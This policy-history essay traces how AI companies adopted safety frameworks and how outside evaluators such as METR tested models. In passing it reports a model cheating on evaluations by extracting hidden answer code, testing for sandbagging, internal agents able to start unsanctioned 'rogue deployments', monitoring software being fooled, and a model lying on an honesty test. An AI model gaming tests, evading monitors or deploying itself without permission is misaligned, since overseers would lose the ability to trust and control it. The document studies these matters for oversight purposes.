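Karnofsky names the designers' three goals in 2023. The first was to create pressure inside companies. Once a company has said publicly that a certain level of capability requires a certain safeguard, its staff will work hard to have it ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The second was to provide a testbed for regulation, since lawmakers would find it easier to require what companies already did or had endorsed. The third was to create common knowledge of the risk. Interest in testing models for dangerous abilities was already high, and he hoped the policies would tie the tests to specific ways harm could happen, so that more people would know when models were becoming dangerous.

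### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government was the first to give the idea an official setting. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, it asked leading AI companies to publish their policies in nine areas, one of which it called "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prepared remarks for the summit on his company's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index page on the AI Alignment Forum, lists the remarks with Hubinger's post and a hostile one, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

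In its reply to the government, OpenAI said it was preparing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It avoided the word "scaling" because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger. On 18 December it published a beta version under a different name, the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies would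 choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments and others where appropriate.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published frameworks later in 2024, bringing the total to five. The other seven companies on METR's December 2025 list, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published their first frameworks that year, most of them in the weeks around the Paris summit.

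All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. Ten months after the deadline, the list had no framework from the other eight signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Chinese companies signed safety pledges more readily than they published safety frameworks. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about their practices, but the commitments did not require each company to publish thresholds for halting a model. The closest Chinese equivalent to a framework came in July 2025, when the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, adapted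 the idea. Their risk management framework set "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A Chinese company may also test for the same dangers without publishing a policy, in which case it would not appear on METR's list.

### What each new participant gained and gave up

Callon's four steps roughly fit this history. In the first step, problematisation, METR and Karnofsky defined the problem as keeping protections ahead of capabilities, and they made evaluation the way for everyone to find out whether to stop. Anthropic was the first company to accept this definition. It gained a reputation for leading on safety and, as it explained in 2026, a way for a fast-growing organisation to make safeguards a requirement for launching models. In return, it gave outsiders a written standard to judge it by. METR gained a working example but gave up control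 of the details, because Anthropic wrote its own levels and safeguards.

The British government's request before Bletchley served as interessement, or holding allies in place. The government asked every company the same question about scaling, which encouraged them to answer in the same terms. It gained documents to show at a summit within weeks and without passing a law, but gave up, at least for the time being, the chance to decide for itself how much danger was acceptable. The request also favoured conditional policies over the immediate pause that some campaigners wanted, though this does not mean that officials set out to weaken the campaign.

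OpenAI and Google DeepMind then enrolled by taking on the role of writing frameworks. As with Callon's scallop researchers and their allies, this involved bargaining. Each company changed the vocabulary and chose which dangers to cover and who would make decisions. Each could now show governments and critics that it had a procedure, but it had to name capability levels that might later delay one of its products. Some people who wanted a pause refused the role that Hubinger offered them. They would have gained a promise that companies would stop under certain conditions, but they would have had to drop their demand to stop now.

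Mobilisation happened at Seoul, where a few signatures came to represent an industry. The governments gained a deadline and a list of companies they could hold to it. The signatories gained official recognition for a type of document they largely controlled, but gave up the option of publishing nothing. As in St Brieuc Bay, some of those represented did not behave as promised, since eight of the twenty were missing from METR's list.

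Callon's model fits less well in one respect, because no single organisation made itself indispensable. A company could satisfy the Seoul commitments without adopting Anthropic's levels or consulting METR, but it became hard to avoid publishing some framework with thresholds in it. METR, the British government and several companies all shaped the result, so the early history looks more like the Berkeley museum case.

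### Did Anthropic's policy lead the others?

Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. It reports that this part of the plan worked, saying that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" and that some companies also built filters like its own against biological weapons misuse.

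The dates support the claim better for OpenAI, which published three months after Anthropic, than for Google DeepMind, which published eight months after. OpenAI knew about Responsible Scaling Policies, because it explained to the British government why it was not using that name. That explanation and OpenAI's later footnote on the parallels between the two companies' reports are good evidence that Anthropic influenced the form of OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI might have written one anyway.

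Government requests are a serious alternative explanation for the spread. The British government made its request after Anthropic released its policy and before OpenAI released its own, so the order of events cannot separate the effect of the request from that of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind said it was following "Responsible Capability Scaling", which suggests that the government influenced it, because the term was the British government's and not Anthropic's or METR's.

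Summit deadlines best explain why so many companies published frameworks in early 2025. Companies as different as Meta, Amazon and xAI published at about the same time, which would be unlikely if each were responding to a document that Anthropic had issued seventeen months earlier. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement, which also suggests that it had the summit in mind. But a deadline was not enough to produce a framework, because eight companies that made the same promise do not appear on METR's list. The deadlines also don't explain why governments asked for thresholds in the first place. Governments may have taken that idea from the early company policies, in which case Anthropic influenced the later companies indirectly.

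Anthropic and OpenAI may both have got the idea for their frameworks from the same few people, rather than one company from the other. According to its first policy, Anthropic developed its tests for autonomous replication in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. Christiano was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and an adviser to the British government's AI taskforce. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, and he wrote in October 2023 that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get such policies adopted. METR's hope in September 2023 that more than one developer would soon adopt a policy fits this explanation, since it suggests that METR knew of interest beyond Anthropic.

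The companies are unlikely to have developed their frameworks entirely independently, because they knew of each other's work and shared advisers. It is more plausible that they did so in part. METR noted that several companies had already promised, in commitments announced by the White House, to test their models for self-replication, so they would have had to decide what to do if they found it. That could explain the general form of the frameworks, but not why the companies' reports are similar.

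Companies therefore probably adopted frameworks for different reasons. Anthropic and METR supplied the early template, which OpenAI credits in its footnotes. Google DeepMind's wording and timing suggest that governments strongly influenced its decision. For most companies that published in 2025, the immediate cause was probably the Seoul deadline.

Participants' accounts cannot settle the matter. Karnofsky is a good witness to what he intended and whom he worked with, and his account agrees with METR's acknowledgements from 2023. But neither he nor Anthropic knows directly why executives at OpenAI or Google decided to publish. Anthropic also benefits from the story that it led and others followed, and both accounts date from 2026, when he and Anthropic were defending a disputed revision of the policy. Internal drafts and messages from the other companies would be better evidence, particularly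 if they showed whether work had begun before 19 September 2023. Participants are more believable when they report a failure, as Anthropic did when it said it had not created the consensus it hoped for.

### The consensus that mostly did not follow

Anthropic planned to put its own safeguards in place when a model reached a capability threshold, and expected to use the evidence to convince governments and other companies to act. In February 2026 it concluded that this attempt to persuade others "did not play out in practice", although it saw some effect.

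The main reason was that the test results were unclear. Anthropic could tell that some models had approached a threshold, but not whether they had passed it. Its models did well on most of the biological weapons tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, but because of its uncertainty it had a weak case for asking others to do the same. It also blamed a political climate that had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.

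Karnofsky's assessment in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more favourable than Anthropic's. He sees some success, because as models improved on the tests, companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards, and Anthropic published more about how it assesses danger. The two assessments seem to differ because Karnofsky counts what companies said and did about their own models, whereas Anthropic had hoped for action by the whole industry and by governments. He agrees with Anthropic about the ambiguity, and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world.

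The 2023 argument was that the policies could suit both worried people and sceptics, as long as tests would eventually show which side was right. Ambiguous results undermine that condition, which is the most important part of the argument. When a result is unclear, worried people want to stop because nobody has ruled out the danger, while sceptics want to continue because nobody has demonstrated it. The shared procedure does not specify who should give way. When a model is near a threshold, people have to make the loose shared version of the policy precise, and boundary objects are poorly suited to that.

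### The pledges of autumn 2026

Two further pledges show that the industry had come to accept some shared language about safety but agreed little on whom to make promises to. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was its chief architect, according to press reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These arrangements check a company's controls, but none sets a threshold at which development must stop. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating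 ambition*, but it has no penalties or timeline.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November, is closer to the Seoul commitments and cites them. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, "building on existing frameworks", and agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate and consistent with existing practice. The signatories therefore accept company frameworks as a starting point but set no shared limit on risk.

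Governments published slightly different versions of the call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The lists of signatories also differ, partly because the call stayed open to new endorsements. Canada's list has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

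The table compares the pledges by ten companies, using METR's list of December 2025 and the Paris lists of 9 and 10 November 2026.

| Company | On METR's list of frameworks | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
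| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. Four of the twelve companies with frameworks on METR's list signed in Paris. The other six companies on the Canadian list, among them Mistral AI and Hugging Face, had no framework on METR's list. Signing in Paris is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has a framework, and Google's absence does not mean it has abandoned its own.

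The governments that did not sign matter more for any common framework. Neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. No Chinese company appears on either list, although Zhipu AI had signed in Seoul two years earlier.

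## How evaluators and raters were drawn in

The companies that signed at Seoul promised to keep risks below thresholds they chose themselves, so someone had to test whether a model had crossed one. In Callon's terms, this makes the evaluation an obligatory passage point for release. Staff who want to launch a model need a result below the threshold, or safeguards to match a result above it. Anyone who wants to delay the launch also needs a test result, because worry alone has no consequence under a framework.

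The company's own result is normally the one that counts. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and its response included an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model. Outside evaluators take part by invitation, and invitations were rare at first. In the first half of 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but it seemed to have had no special access in the following year, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024).

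Invitations from developers later became common. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an index of fifteen reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve describe partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

### What the evaluators do

METR helped design the frameworks and also tests models against them, examining what the models can do on their own. It reviews companies' risk assessments and offers advice to companies writing frameworks. Under a paid contract, it also gives technical help to a regulator, the European AI Office. By late 2026, it was also investigating a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

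Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game one assessment, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, according to the trade news site Forkast.

Two government bodies also test models by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute partners with METR and helps fund it. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

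The American terms are hard to examine. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. An official did not immediately describe the measures or say how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House still had not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

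### One review from start to finish

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's policy did not yet require outside review of its current models, but the company was running pilot reviews, and METR took part in one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes a timeline of the process.

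The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement to the report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it near zero.

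Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had other objections to the survey. Employees could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, which might have encouraged them to rule that out. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR also doubted, based on its own research, that people can judge how much AI affects their work. The wider argument also had a gap, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

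METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two final versions on 27 April. One final version reviewed the report as it stood. The other took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make and dropped two objections, including the one about the miscounted answer.

METR published its findings on 8 May. It agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". METR based its agreement largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

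METR tested the model as well as reading Anthropic's account of it, so it passed the check suggested by Power's work on auditing. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so the review could not have stopped its release. But the review could embarrass Anthropic or improve the company's next survey, and it gave Anthropic a reason to correct its report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but allowed it to be published without redactions.

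### Who controls the tests and the findings

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 came closer to a release decision. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. It chose its own software tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

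The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is enrolment in Callon's sense, since METR chose its own tests and methods but used them to answer a question that OpenAI had defined by writing the threshold.

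OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed METR's post before publication. Both sides understood informally that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the model, so the public could not respond to them before the launch. METR had no formal say in the launch, and the US government had more influence. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the preview.

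The terms of METR's work varied considerably during 2026.

| METR's work | What it could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, May | Risk report, unpublished supplement, answers from staff | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May | Internal models with raw reasoning, private information on their use | No right to approve the report; could redact private information or leave silently |
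| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final model, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | Could block conclusions that relied on private information |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had |

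Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to do the October review before Anthropic offered broader access, which would explain why the review looks like a step backwards. Anthropic announced that offer on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

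METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But readers could not check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

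The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement.

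### Whether dependence on access weakens evaluators

METR takes no payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations that their employees make or direct, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says it has to compete with AI companies for staff because evaluators need to understand the latest safety research.

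A company can influence an evaluator without paying it, because the company can deny it future access. The best evidence is METR's account of its own concessions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and judgement calls. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR objected to redactions only when the case was fairly strong. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

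These concessions may not have changed METR's main conclusion, which was unflattering to the companies. METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments very hard to shut down. Still, leaving out comparisons between companies benefits those with the weakest practices, because readers cannot tell which they are.

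METR defends cooperation with developers as a way to work out methods before anyone requires them. Without such cooperation, no outsider could examine unreleased models, internal incidents or monitoring systems. For example, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors its AI agents.

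Outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to check its internal systems, but they can test released models without it, as METR did with the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Such tests can measure what a released model does, but they come too late to affect its release.

The improvement in terms during 2026 also supports METR's approach, and the November disagreement is evidence that METR did not stay silent in exchange for access. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release, or that a company had broken its own framework, would be a harder test. None of these five pieces of work reached either conclusion, so they cannot show how a company would respond.

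Contracts may also conceal evaluations from the public. METR's confidentiality rules cover its relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer METR is working with, and they use codenames (METR, 2026). This protects trade secrets and makes companies more willing to share. But any company in the four-company project could have left without METR announcing it, so a list of participants does not reliably show which companies were willing to face scrutiny. Readers also cannot know what an evaluator asked to test but could not.

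### How raters give frameworks standing

Raters avoid many of these problems because they can work from published documents. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' frameworks against its own criteria for good risk management and has found all of them weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give companies letter grades. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks what the companies do about safety.

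Even a low score can strengthen a framework's standing. To score the document, a rater has to treat it as a reasonable place to look for a company's safety practice. The natural way to fix a low score is to improve the framework, and a company can sometimes raise its ranking by changing the text. A company with a weak framework will usually score higher than one with none. Rankings also give journalists and investors a reason to ask about frameworks.

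The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It still campaigns for much stronger controls, but in its index it judges companies partly on the quality of their frameworks. A rater who thinks frameworks are the wrong instrument cannot express that view by grading a framework's quality.

Raters can also change what people expect from a framework. Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that companies should give outside evaluators deeper access than ordinary users get, and that publishing the results could make companies accountable. Anthropic's arrangement with METR now includes much of this, though his criticism may not be the reason.

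It is uncertain how much scoring strengthens the frameworks. Better evidence would be companies citing their scores to customers or regulators, or rewriting a framework to match a rater's criteria. Press coverage may confer authority in a similar way. The Associated Press story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the November estimate to "an independent monitoring group", which sounds more official than the role METR had claimed for itself in June.

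### Proposals for independent verifiers

The outside reviewers in Anthropic's 2026 policy must be free of major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic appoints them and only has to use them in narrow circumstances. A third party must also check each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe. GovAI therefore thought that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argued that few established organisations could do broader reviews. GovAI replied that committing to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

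According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not. METR reviewed two sections anyway, which was more than the policy required. Anthropic has since named two more evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free model access makes that last condition harder to judge, even for METR.

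Others want governments to take part. In a 2025 submission to the US government, METR recommended that the government prepare to require outside oversight of safety plans above some scale of development, if circumstances warrant it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence instead of complete reliance on "institutional faith".

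*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the most detailed alternative, in which the government would license and oversee several private auditors. Developers could choose whether to take part. The auditors would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball prefers this to a central regulator, which he expects to adapt too slowly, and wants the auditors to examine whole companies because individual models change so often.

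Such a body would have leverage that METR lacks, because a developer that refused it access could lose a valuable legal protection. But that protection would also prevent some people harmed through misuse from suing the developer. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost and methods, but developers might then favour the most lenient one, which would push the bodies to lower their standards. His proposal includes safeguards against this. A government could remove the incentive more directly by assigning an auditor to each developer, though it would give up much of the competition that Ball considers essential.

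## What companies did when their commitments applied

The best evidence that a framework binds a company is what the company did when a commitment applied. Many commitments are never really tested, because they are easy to keep or no model has come near the threshold. The informative cases are those in which a model has plausibly reached a threshold and the safeguard loses the company money, customers or time. If the company's practice has decoupled from its framework, the gap should be visible in these cases.

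### Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company classified its safeguards by numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had needed only ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the stricter ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

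Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, even if only because the results were unclear, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it could not make the same case for Opus 4. The new model scored too high on the quick biology tests for Anthropic to rule out the danger. Those scores did not prove that the model was dangerous, because a model that answers questions about a pathogen may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

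Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presented the decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and might remove them if later tests cleared it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations that began in anticipation of future models. But once the company could not clear Opus 4, its policy did not allow it to release the model with ASL-2 safeguards.

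The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model to give long chains of dangerous instructions. They were not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, then trained new classifiers on similar examples generated from the ones they found. It added more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the fact, and let some users work without the filters.

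Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and company computers would run only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, stealing them would take a long time, which would give security staff a chance to notice and block the transfer.

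Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, which also helped coordinate people with other priorities, including engineers who ran the production systems, staff who handled customer complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and partners who offered the models on other platforms. Even so, he is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort put into it.

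Karnofsky is more critical of the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster but also concentrated effort on protecting the model weights and limiting outgoing data. He worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it should stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data.

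This is good evidence that the commitment changed what Anthropic did, especially since Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, admits that some of the changes may have been poor choices. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have kept the commitment if doing so had been much harder. The classifiers required moderately more computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, but Anthropic later described the overall burden on its operations as reasonable.

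The next level would have been far harder to meet. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Such pressure could unintentionally affect evidence like the survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had kept the less demanding commitment. In February 2026, before it had declared that any model had reached the higher level, it replaced the policy and removed the commitment that might have stopped its work.

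### Disputes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also ran tests that could not rule out that their new models could help someone develop biological weapons, and both companies strengthened their protections, as Bengio and colleagues reported. OpenAI did so in July for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Three rivals therefore accepted some burden on uncertain evidence, though the safeguards allowed each company to go ahead with its release.

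In February 2026, two releases led to disputes about whether the companies had followed their frameworks. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks breaches of these policies, gives the fullest account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, its first model to reach that level. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself would pursue harmful aims. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

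OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found nothing ambiguous in the wording. OpenAI may have been sincere about its intent, but its reading made the commitment depend on an ability it could not reliably measure. The company settled the question in its own favour, and there was nobody to appeal to.

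Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests and found the update safe. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

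That inference is plausible but unproven, and a higher score on puzzles does not mean that a model has become better at anything dangerous. If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept its commitment to evaluate the model and failed only to tell the public in time. During the week when it mattered, outsiders could not have known whether Google had run those tests.

A precise threshold does not prevent such disputes, because a company can still argue about which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

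OpenAI faced a more demanding commitment in September 2026, when it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework calls for a halt to development at that level. A dated record of which development work stopped, and for how long, would be better evidence of commitment than any of the earlier cases.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Single cases may be unrepresentative, since critics pick out failures and companies publicise successes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, instead examined all 16 companies that had made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. The commitments are broader than the safety frameworks, covering matters such as watermarks and research on bias, but the two overlap. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 policy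 helped to satisfy the commitments.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

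The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best where a commitment suited their business or required nothing of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images met it automatically. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest, and 11 of the companies scored zero on it. (Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the main text, and the individual scores they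 describe fit the lower figure.)

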